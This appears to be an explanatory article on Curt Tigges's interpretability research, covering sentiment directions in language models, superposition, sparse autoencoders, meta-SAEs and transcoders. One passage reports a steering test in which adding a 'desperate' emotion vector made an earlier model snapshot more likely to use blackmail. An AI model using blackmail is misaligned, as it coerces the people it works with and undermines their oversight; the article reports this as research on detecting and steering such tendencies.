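# Curt Tigges on linear representations and sparse autoencoders

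## Curt Tigges's work and the ideas behind it

Curt Tigges is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. Tigges co-led a 2023 study of how language models represent sentiment, meaning the positive or negative tone of a text, and later worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's internal numbers into parts a person might be able to name. Three questions recur in this work. Does a model store a concept such as sentiment as a direction in the space of its internal numbers? Are the parts that a sparse autoencoder finds units the model uses, or partly a product of the autoencoder's settings? And how should researchers judge a sparse autoencoder when nobody has a list of right answers to check it against?

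### Career

In April 2023 Tigges published a forum post on transformers (the network design behind most language models) trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer. That October, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction mostly captures sentiment in models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Tigges was then at EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind Pythia. The project ran through SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, and the programme paid for two months in Berkeley. Tigges was also affiliated with EleutherAI the next year, when Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) published *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models through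 300 billion tokens of training and found that individual components swapped roles while the algorithm they carried out stayed much the same.

By 2025 Tigges's papers listed a different affiliation, Decode Research, which builds and operates Neuronpedia, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). Anyone can use the site to look up an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and see a dashboard of the text that activates it most strongly and the output words it promotes or suppresses. According to *decode research compute for generating dashboards*, a Manifund funding page that names Joseph Bloom and Tigges, Decode planned to generate 40 million of these dashboards, with explanations written by a language model.

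Tigges's two main papers on sparse autoencoders date from this period. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the tools do not converge on one complete list of a model's basic parts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests that go beyond the measures developers usually use to train and compare sparse autoencoders.

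In August 2025 Tigges was a core contributor to *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a post by Lindsey, Ameisen and 16 others on tracing computations inside language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, lists the post among its own research, but that alone doesn't prove that Tigges worked there. The authors came from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, and the author list doesn't show each person's employer.

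### Directions in activation space

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use because studying it takes little compute.

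The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. A direction is a vector of length one. To read a property off an activation, one projects the activation onto that property's direction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose a toy model's sentiment direction is (0.6, 0.8), and that the activations for three words are as follows:

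| Word | Activation | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| great | (1, 3) | 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 |
| terrible | (2, −4) | 1.2 − 3.2 = −2 |
| table | (4, −3) | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 |

The projection sorts the words correctly, but neither coordinate does so alone. "Terrible" scores higher than "great" on the first coordinate, and "table" looks almost as negative as "terrible" on the second. The sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found in real models were also spread over many coordinates, so nobody could have spotted them by inspecting one coordinate at a time.

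The same arithmetic lets us intervene on activations. Patching "great" along the sentiment direction with the value from "terrible" replaces its reading of 3 with −2. This moves the activation five units against the direction, from (1, 3) to (−2, −1), and keeps whatever else was particular to "great". Ablating sentiment instead sets the reading to zero, which moves the activation from (1, 3) to (−0.8, 0.6).

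These interventions matter because correlation is weak evidence that a model uses a direction. A classifier trained on activations may separate positive from negative words along a direction the model never uses. Tigges and colleagues criticized probing, the practice of training such classifiers, on these grounds in their 2024 circuits paper. If patching along the direction flips the model's output, the direction has at least some causal role.

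The hypothesis describes a tendency, and some properties fit badly on a single line. Days of the week are the standard example. Monday follows Sunday, so their natural shape is a circle, which needs two dimensions. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others, who found that a cluster of GPT-2 dictionary entries traces a cycle for weekday names. Whether a single line is enough is still an open question even for sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a shared sentiment direction and investigates whether the way a text uses sentiment changes the representation further.

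### Superposition

If each concept had its own direction at right angles to all the others, GPT-2 small could represent only 768 concepts per layer, fewer than language involves. Superposition is the idea that models represent more concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between them. Tigges and colleagues take the idea from a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and others on toy models.

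A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), and its projections onto the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative projections to zero gives the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), and the projections are 1, 1 and −2. Both features that are present then register at half their true strength.

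So the scheme works as long as features rarely occur together. A space with 768 dimensions has far more than 768 nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference between any two can be small. Tigges and colleagues saw a hint of this interference in their own data. Neutral words had a wide range of values along the sentiment direction, whereas a direction reserved for sentiment would have put them all close to zero.

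Superposition makes it hard to understand a network by studying its neurons. There are fewer neurons than concepts, and many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers had hoped to use neurons as the basic units of explanation, but Leask and colleagues say polysemanticity prevented this. The alternative was to look for a dictionary, a list of many more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, chosen so that each activation combines only a few of them. The mathematics already existed, as Bruno Olshausen and David Field had worked on such sparse, overcomplete codes in the 1990s to model vision.

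### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary by trying to rebuild activations from a few entries. Leask and colleagues describe it with two equations. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x has n numbers and f has m, one for each dictionary entry, or latent. The number m is the dictionary size. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The function σ keeps the strengths from going negative and, in most designs, leaves most of them at zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions plus an offset. In the canonical-units paper, the GPT-2 dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, but the average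 number of active latents per token, called the L0, was only about 35 to 44.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises using too many latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Counting the active latents provides no gradient for training, so the basic design penalises the sum of their strengths (the L1 norm) instead.

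The three directions from the superposition example can serve as a dictionary of three latents, with offsets of zero and λ = 0.1. The activation (2, 0) switches on the first latent at strength 2. The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. However, the penalty makes the loss lowest at a strength of 1.95, so the SAE learns strengths that are slightly too low. Training could also reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the columns of W_dec longer and the strengths smaller. Developers prevent this by holding the columns at length one.

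Several later designs change how the SAE achieves sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any strength below it.

Even with these changes, a latent may not correspond to a feature, meaning a property that the model itself computes. In the earlier example, the activation (1, 1.73) contains two features. An SAE can reconstruct it exactly by activating the two correct latents at strength 2 each, for a penalty of 0.4. If the dictionary also had a fourth latent pointing midway between them, at (0.5, 0.87), that latent alone at strength 2 would give the same perfect reconstruction for a penalty of 0.2. The loss would therefore be lower with the fourth latent, even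 though the example has only three features and this latent represents a combination of two of them. A bigger dictionary has more room for such combinations. Leask and colleagues looked for them in real models by swapping latents between SAEs of different sizes and by training SAEs on the directions of other SAEs.

The loss is also a doubtful measure for comparing tools. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could in principle reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent active at a time. Researchers would learn nothing from it about how the model organises its information. Reconstruction error and sparsity are proxies for usefulness, and SAEBench adds downstream tasks such as removing a bias from a classifier.

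A further worry is that a dictionary can reproduce a model's behaviour on individual prompts and still miss the shape of the model's representations. The August 2025 post dealt mostly with transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output. Lindsey and colleagues reported that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers had found evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The transcoders' entries for the same task did not show the helix and instead resembled a lookup table for particular combinations of inputs.

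### Who did what

ML Anthology's page for Curt Tigges lists seven publications, counting workshop and conference versions separately. The papers discussed here all have several authors, and Tigges's role in them varies considerably.

Tigges and Oskar Hollinsworth were equal first authors on the sentiment paper, listed in random order. Later work, such as *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, cites the sentiment direction under Tigges's name. But according to the paper's contribution statement, Hollinsworth investigated the direction and ran the experiments that convinced the others it was causally meaningful. Tigges analysed the circuits, the sets of components that carry out the task, and discovered what the paper calls the summarization motif, in which models gather sentiment at places such as commas and names before using it. Neel Nanda, the project's mentor,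 suggested the initial brief.

Tigges is fifth of eight authors on the canonical-units paper, with Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann as joint first authors. This authorship is evidence that Tigges agreed with the paper's argument, but only weak evidence of who thought of it.

SAEBench names Tigges as one of five equal contributors, with credit for helping to build and maintain the infrastructure and to implement the core metrics. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager, Nanda and Samuel Marks designed the suite and chose its evaluations, and Karvonen and Rager wrote most of the manuscript. Tigges was also one of three lead authors on the August 2025 post's section about building transcoders, which found that transcoders spanning several layers generally did better than those confined to one. The passage about shattered geometry comes from a different section, by Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen.

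Tigges has written some comments on online research forums. They are short and informal, but he chose the wording alone.

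## One direction for sentiment, 2023 to 2024

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) published a new version of the October 2023 sentiment study a year later as a workshop paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*. They added newer models, including some from the Gemma, Qwen and StableLM families, and a test on longer film reviews. The central experiments and most of their numbers stayed the same.

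### Fitting a direction

The researchers began with a toy task that even small models can do. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with either two positive words (incredible, enjoyed) or two negative ones (horrible, hated), and the model predicted the next word. To score its answer, they used logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. They averaged the logits of five positive words such as "great" and subtracted the average for five negative words such as "terrible". A difference above zero means the model favors a positive review.

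Next they recorded the residual stream at the adjective and looked for a direction that separates positive prompts from negative ones. The 2023 version tried five methods. Mean difference subtracts the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Logistic regression trains a classifier on the labelled activations and uses its weights as the direction. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. Principal component analysis (PCA) also uses no labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most.

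Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the odd one out, because it takes the model's output into account. It pairs a positive prompt with a negative one, then patches the first prompt's activation a_p along a candidate direction θ with the value from the second prompt's activation a_n:

a_p → a_p − (a_p · θ)θ + (a_n · θ)θ

The rest of the model then runs as usual. Gradient descent adjusts θ so that these swaps shift the logit difference as much as possible. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the sentiment paper, had introduced the method with others earlier in 2023.

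The five directions were close to one another, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 100% for identical directions and 0% for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the pairs ranged from 72.6% (DAS and k-means) to 99.1% (logistic regression and mean difference), while a random direction never exceeded 2.4%. Tigges and colleagues took all five to be noisy estimates of one direction. That seems fair for GPT-2, although 72.6% is still an angle of 43 degrees. The directions are much less similar in the newer models. In StableLM-3B, the similarity between DAS and k-means is only 29.5%, an angle of 73 degrees. That is far above chance, but it is hard to call them the same direction.

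A direction fitted to a few dozen adjectives might be useless elsewhere, so the researchers tried it on ordinary web text. They took the tokens with the most extreme projections in GPT-2 small, the top and bottom 0.1%, and asked GPT-4 to label their sentiment. In the 2023 version the directions agreed with GPT-4 on 78% to 89% of tokens, depending on the method, and the researchers gave GPT-4's labels only a cursory check. (The 2024 version prints identical accuracies for GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b, which looks like a copying error.)

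The projection also responds to context. In "Don't doubt it", the projection of "doubt" is negative in the early layers of GPT-2 small and positive in later ones. The researchers wrote 27 examples of this kind. Between the first and tenth layers, the sign flipped in 78% of them with the PCA direction and in all of them with the logistic regression direction.

### Patching along the direction

None of this shows that the model uses the direction, so the researchers tested that by patching Pythia-1.4b's activations along each candidate direction in a single layer, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They used toy prompts with unseen adjectives and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews in which people have labelled every phrase. From the treebank, they kept phrases that the model already classified correctly and grouped them into 460 pairs of equal-length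 phrases.

The results below are for each method's best layer. A 100% change in logit difference means the model's preference reversed at full strength, so at 50% it has no preference.

| Method | Toy prompts: change in logit difference | Toy prompts: predictions flipped | Treebank: change in logit difference | Treebank: predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
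| DAS, two dimensions | 110.4% | 95.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

DAS learned from a small set of adjectives in one fixed template, so it is impressive that it flips more than half of the treebank predictions. The other methods flip fewer than a fifth. Part of that gap arises because a prediction flips only when its own shift in logit difference passes 50%. The average shift is very close to 50% for DAS and well below it for logistic regression, which shifts the logit difference about two-thirds as far.

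Even so, the gap makes "a single direction" a less precise claim than it sounds. The methods find roughly similar directions, but those directions don't give the same control over the model. A direction that classifies sentiment well may still give little control. Logistic regression agreed with GPT-4 most often in the GPT-2 test, yet here it flips less than a third as many treebank predictions as DAS. Even the best single direction fails to flip nearly half of the treebank pairs, at least when the patch covers only one layer.

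DAS can also search for a plane or a three-dimensional space instead of a line. Patching two dimensions carried over to real reviews worse than patching one, and three did worse still, presumably because the extra dimensions fitted quirks of the toy prompts. This is decent evidence for one dimension, since patching two should have carried over better if sentiment needed a second. But the toy prompts vary in little besides good and bad, so training on them could not have found a second dimension that matters only in real reviews.

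### Sentiment at commas and names

Tigges's main contribution to the study concerned how sentiment information moves through the model. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the toy task, some heads at the last token attend directly to "incredible" and "enjoyed", as one would expect. GPT-2 small also uses an indirect route, known as the summarization motif. Two heads in layer 7 collect sentiment from the adjective and the verb and write it at the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Heads in layers 8 and 9 then read it from there and pass it to the end of the prompt.

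To measure how much sentiment information passes through punctuation, the researchers tested Pythia-2.8b on short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Each story ends with one character's name and "feels very", and the model should favour "excited" or "nervous" accordingly. The researchers patched in values from a story with the feelings reversed, while freezing the attention patterns so that every head attended to the same tokens. Patching the phrases about parties, but not the punctuation, cut the logit difference by 38%. Patching only the commas and periods cut it by 37%. Patching everything cut it by 75%, so about half of the effect passed through punctuation.

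Distance also affects how much the periods matter relative to the phrases. Patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when no filler text followed each phrase, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 tokens of filler about red hats and bicycles.

The half-and-half split is specific to Pythia-2.8b. In Mistral-7b, patching the punctuation lowered the logit difference by 100%, while patching everything lowered it by 155% (anything over 100% reverses the preference). In Qwen-7b the figures were 36% and 145%. All the models Tigges and colleagues tested showed some summarization, but the amount varied a lot.

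The treebank is a more natural test because nobody placed its commas for the experiment. The researchers kept only reviews that had at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then ablated the DAS direction in every layer by setting the projection to its average.

| What they ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Above-chance accuracy lost | Drop in logit difference |
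|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | 76% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | 36% | 18% |
| Whole activation, commas only | 81% | 38% | 17% |
| Random directions, all tokens | over 99% | under 2% | under 1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model's accuracy could fall by 50 points. Ablating the direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, or 76% of that range, and ablating it at commas lowered it by 18 points, or 36%. Commas therefore account for nearly half of the direction's effect on accuracy (18 of 38 points), but only a quarter of its effect on logit difference (18 of 71). The quarter is probably the better estimate of how much sentiment passes through commas, because accuracy depends on how many reviews happen to be near the borderline. Ablating the whole activation at commas did hardly any more damage than ablating sentiment alone, so sentiment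 seems to be most of what the model uses there for this task.

The effect was larger on the longer reviews, from the film site IMDB. Ablating the direction at every token and layer cut Pythia-2.8b's accuracy from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of its above-chance accuracy.

### The authors' doubts

Both versions of the paper discuss whether the direction is one thing. Tigges and colleagues suspected that it would split into more specific kinds of sentiment. They also wondered whether they had only found the difference between a "positive" direction and a "negative" one. They decided that this question has no definite answer, because the model also has a direction for emotionally loaded words in general, whether good or bad. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then p = x + y stands for positive sentiment and n = x − y for negative sentiment. Both pairs of directions describe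 the same plane, so "great" can be written as x + y or as p alone, and "terrible" as x − y or as n alone.

The choice does matter for a sparse autoencoder, because its latents can't have negative strengths. One latent can't cover both ends of y, so the autoencoder would need two, something like p and n.

The authors also worried that DAS, which searches for whatever direction changes the output, might overfit or push activations into a state that never occurs naturally. They included logistic regression as a sanity check. Its direction flipped 16.8% of treebank predictions, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. This supports the existence of a causal direction, but not the size of the DAS result. The ablation figures for the treebank and IMDB also depend on DAS, and the paper gives no matching figures for the simpler methods.

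The long-term aim was to detect dangerous computation such as deception. The authors didn't expect deception to work the same way as sentiment, and wrote that a single "deception direction" seemed "a bit naive to postulate".

### Verifying one concept or listing many

The 2023 conclusion also compared the study with dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, in which researchers first list many features and then work out what each one means. Tigges and colleagues instead started from a concept they already understood and checked whether the model represents it. They argued that this requires far fewer resources because toy data and very simple fitting methods are enough. The 2024 conclusion leaves out the comparison.

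Starting from a concept takes little work, but researchers can then find only what they thought to look for. If the model divides things up differently, they may get an average of several features without noticing. A dictionary can turn up concepts that nobody had in mind, but its entries may not be the ones the model uses. Researchers can also use each approach to check the other. Karvonen and colleagues, for instance, later tested whether a few latents are enough to classify known concepts such as sentiment.

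### Linear concepts since 2024

The most thorough follow-up is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which is close to the mean-difference method of 2023. They say that Tigges and colleagues made similar observations about sentiment, including its causal effect on output and its response to negation.

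Sentiment shows up again in this much larger model. The 171 emotion vectors vary most along a line from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and positions on it correlate with human ratings of pleasantness at r = 0.81. But that line accounts for only 26% of the variation. "Desperate" and "sad" are both negative, yet the first vector promotes words like "urgent" and "bankrupt", while the second promotes "grief" and "tears". So the authors seem to have been right to suspect in 2023 that there is a general sentiment axis, but that it doesn't capture most of what distinguishes one emotion from another.

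Sofroniew and colleagues warn that simple word embeddings might show a similar layout, so their steering experiments are stronger evidence. In a test scenario, adding the "desperate" vector made an earlier snapshot of the model more likely to use blackmail, and adding the "calm" vector made it less likely.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the model represents the current speaker's emotions along one set of directions and the other speaker's along another, nearly perpendicular set. Film reviews couldn't have shown this because they have only one speaker. A further experiment shows a risk of choosing a concept first and then looking for it in the model. They trained a classifier to detect a character's lasting emotional state, even when the character isn't expressing it. It scored between 39% and 83% on held-out dialogues, where chance was 7%, but the passages that activated it most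 in natural documents had little emotional content. They concluded that if the model represents such a state at all, it probably does so nonlinearly or in the information that attention stores for later use.

Research on political views also moved from one dimension to several. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Evans and Schein prompted three open models to write as particular US lawmakers. They found attention heads whose activations linearly predict each lawmaker's score on a standard scale of ideology. Probes trained only on lawmakers also predicted the slant of news outlets, and intervening on those heads moved the models' text to the left or right. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) then described learning a separate vector for each of several dimensions of political opinion.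 *Persona Perspectives* (2026) still uses the averaging method, citing the 2023 sentiment paper, to build 33 axes of meaning, each from ten pairs of opposed words.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) formally define features that don't fit on a line, such as days of the week, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They accept that one-dimensional features exist, but call a feature with more dimensions irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. The weekday circle meets this definition. Knowing a day's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to one or two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and most days need both coordinates. Sentiment might well not meet it, because if p and n are perpendicular and no word is both positive and negative, the plane they span splits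 into two one-dimensional features.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which the models completed correctly about 60% of the time. Then they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and couldn't say whether such features are rare or their search was too weak.

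Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that Llama-3.1-8B treats even the weekday circle as seven separate states, with nothing meaningful in between. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, which is evidence against Engels and colleagues' suggestion that positions between two days might stand for the time of day. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

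## Whether SAE latents are the model's own units, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to list a model's features can't assume that the SAE's latents match anything in the model. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic conjectured that an SAE with a large enough dictionary might find a model's "true features". Leask and colleagues, including Tigges, argued in 2025 that larger SAEs are unlikely to find them.

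They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means there is only one such set. Complete means the set includes every feature needed to explain the network, and atomic means none of its units can be divided into smaller parts.

### Finer latents and new ones

Bricken's group had already run into a complication called feature splitting. One of their SAEs had a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents took its place, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. A later Anthropic study found that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent at all, so a small SAE is not always just a coarser version of a large one.

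In July 2024 Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, separated the two cases by moving latents from one SAE into another. They compared the decoder direction of each latent in the larger SAE with every decoder direction in the smaller one. If the highest cosine similarity was 0.7 or less, they called the latent novel. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent, meaning it resembles a latent the smaller SAE already has. Then they added each latent to the smaller SAE on its own and measured the change in squared error.

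If the smaller SAE already reconstructs the word "with" correctly, at strength 3, adding a near-copy of that latent from the larger SAE brings the total to about 6 and increases the error. Adding a latent for something the smaller SAE lacks reduces the error. Bussmann and Leask found both kinds of latent in GPT-2 small. The SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents each had one for "with", and the two directions had a similarity of 0.99. The larger SAE also had a latent for "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, was for words like "suggest" and "note".

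Their counts for this pair of SAEs were as follows:

| Latents in the larger SAE | Lowered the error | Raised the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity 0.7 or less) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

Of the novel latents, 96% lowered the error, compared with 32% of the others. So the smaller SAE was missing information, and a latent's direction alone is a good guide to whether it supplies some of it. Adding all 657 at once cut the error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two SAEs.

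The share of the larger dictionary that counts as new depends on the criterion. The post's summary gives about 35%, but the counts give 43% (657 of 1,536). If every latent that lowered the error counted as new, the share would be 59%. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that they chose the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrarily, near the point where adding latents begins to raise the error on balance.

Bussmann and Leask share equal credit for the post, and Tigges wasn't an author. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) then turned it into a workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, with Tigges as fourth of six authors. They warned that researchers might be using SAEs that lack features crucial to the task they are studying.

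Stitching can also turn one SAE into another step by step. Leask and colleagues went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages, first adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of similar latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE. Adding latents raised L0, while swapping lowered it on average because the larger SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents. Both steps reduced the error on average across the whole sequence, although swaps made one at a time generally increased it.

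The error dropped from 1.89 to 1.14 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, while the L0 barely changed. The error was still falling at the largest sizes, so even the largest dictionary showed no sign of being complete.

### Why larger dictionaries combine features

Adding latents to an SAE does not necessarily reveal more basic units, because the sparsity penalty favours latents that combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. It then has a "blue square" latent and a "blue circle" latent, but no latent for blue.

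Cosine similarity can miss such combinations. If blue and square are perpendicular and equally strong, the direction for "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to each, barely above the threshold. With three such parts the similarity is 0.58, and stitching would label the latent novel although it contains nothing new. Adding a combination of things that the smaller SAE already reconstructs should raise the error, but only 29 of the 657 novel latents did so. This suggests that few of them were combinations, at least in these two small dictionaries.

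To look for combinations directly, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and learned to reconstruct each decoder direction from about four of them. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues had published the method in August 2024 in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. Tigges was not among the post's six authors.

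The best-known example is a latent that responds to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents represent scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Some of these parts concern spelling and others meaning, so the decomposition is closer to a list of what the latent has in common with other latents than to a definition of the concept.

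To check whether such lists are informative, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, so the topic alone would often be enough to identify the right one. Some information also leaked, because the model had written each meta-latent's description after reading about the latents that meta-latent helps to build, including the right answer. The leak was probably small, since a meta-latent helps to build 85 latents on average.

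The meta-SAE's latents, called meta-latents, also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with a dictionary of 3,072 entries. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest directions from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This suggests that the parts that make up a large SAE's latents are often much the same as a small SAE's latents.

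### How far the argument reaches

The two experiments count against the hope that one dictionary size is the right one, because small dictionaries leave out some features and large ones contain latents that combine several. One size could still be right if larger dictionaries gained all the missing features before any combinations appeared, but in GPT-2 they gain both kinds of latent together.

The evidence on whether SAEs learn a unique set of latents is more mixed. When Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Most of the disagreement came from changing the size. Other researchers have reported that learned dictionaries are unstable from one training run to the next, so this level of agreement may not hold in general.

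The claim that the model computes with the meta-latents needs more evidence. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decompositions leave out nearly half of what distinguishes the latents. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't settle the question. A model could represent Einstein as a single feature whose direction points partly towards science because this helps later layers predict scientific words. The vector would still break down into parts, but the model wouldn't have to use them separately. Settling this takes interventions on the model, like those in the sentiment study.

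It is also easy to read too much into the title. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and that SAEs may be useful even if they don't find such units. They studied two models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and did not study very large SAEs. They also had to lower the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 for Gemma's SAEs, so the standard for calling a latent "novel" differs between the two models.

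Their advice is to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task. An appendix gives some support for this, since they used one latent at a time as a classifier on eight datasets and found that the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets. But finding the dictionary that works best on a task only shows a researcher which description is convenient. The researcher needs other evidence to say that the model uses the same description. Tigges and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in 2023, when they suspected that their sentiment direction would split into finer ones.

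### Transcoder features and neurons

Whether latents are the model's own units matters most when researchers try to trace a computation from one step to the next. The August 2025 report by Lindsey and colleagues does this with attribution graphs, which map how the transcoder latents (the report calls them "features") active on one prompt influence each other and the output. When Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph shows latents for Texas and then latents that promote the answer "Austin". It also shows shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin.

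Other graphs are harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to use latents that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with latents for the rhyme itself. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen, who wrote that part of the report, say it isn't yet clear whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces.

Hanna and colleagues describe a similar problem in a graph of GPT-2 completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. One latent was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. An earlier study, which did not use transcoders, had described the same computation differently. Hanna and colleagues think such latents are probably narrow because training rewards transcoders for being sparse. The same pressure produces "blue square" latents in SAEs,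 so switching to transcoders does not remove it.

Tigges co-led the section on training transcoders, which treats sparsity as a practical trade-off. Tigges and colleagues scored each transcoder by how much of the influence in its graphs came from the input rather than from the transcoder's errors. For a given final sparsity, they got the best scores by training transcoders to be less sparse than the final graph and then pruning. They suggest 5 to 10 times as many active latents during training as in the final graph. They don't discuss canonical units, but the result is another reason to be wary of pushing sparsity too far in training.

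In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers need a learned dictionary at all. Each transformer layer has a block called an MLP, which computes the values of many neurons and then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had used this mixed output. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' values before the mixing and needed circuits about 100 times smaller.

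They mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which should follow "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked neurons by estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. With a better method for estimating influence, keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them almost eliminated it. The resulting circuits were as sparse as those built from SAE latents.

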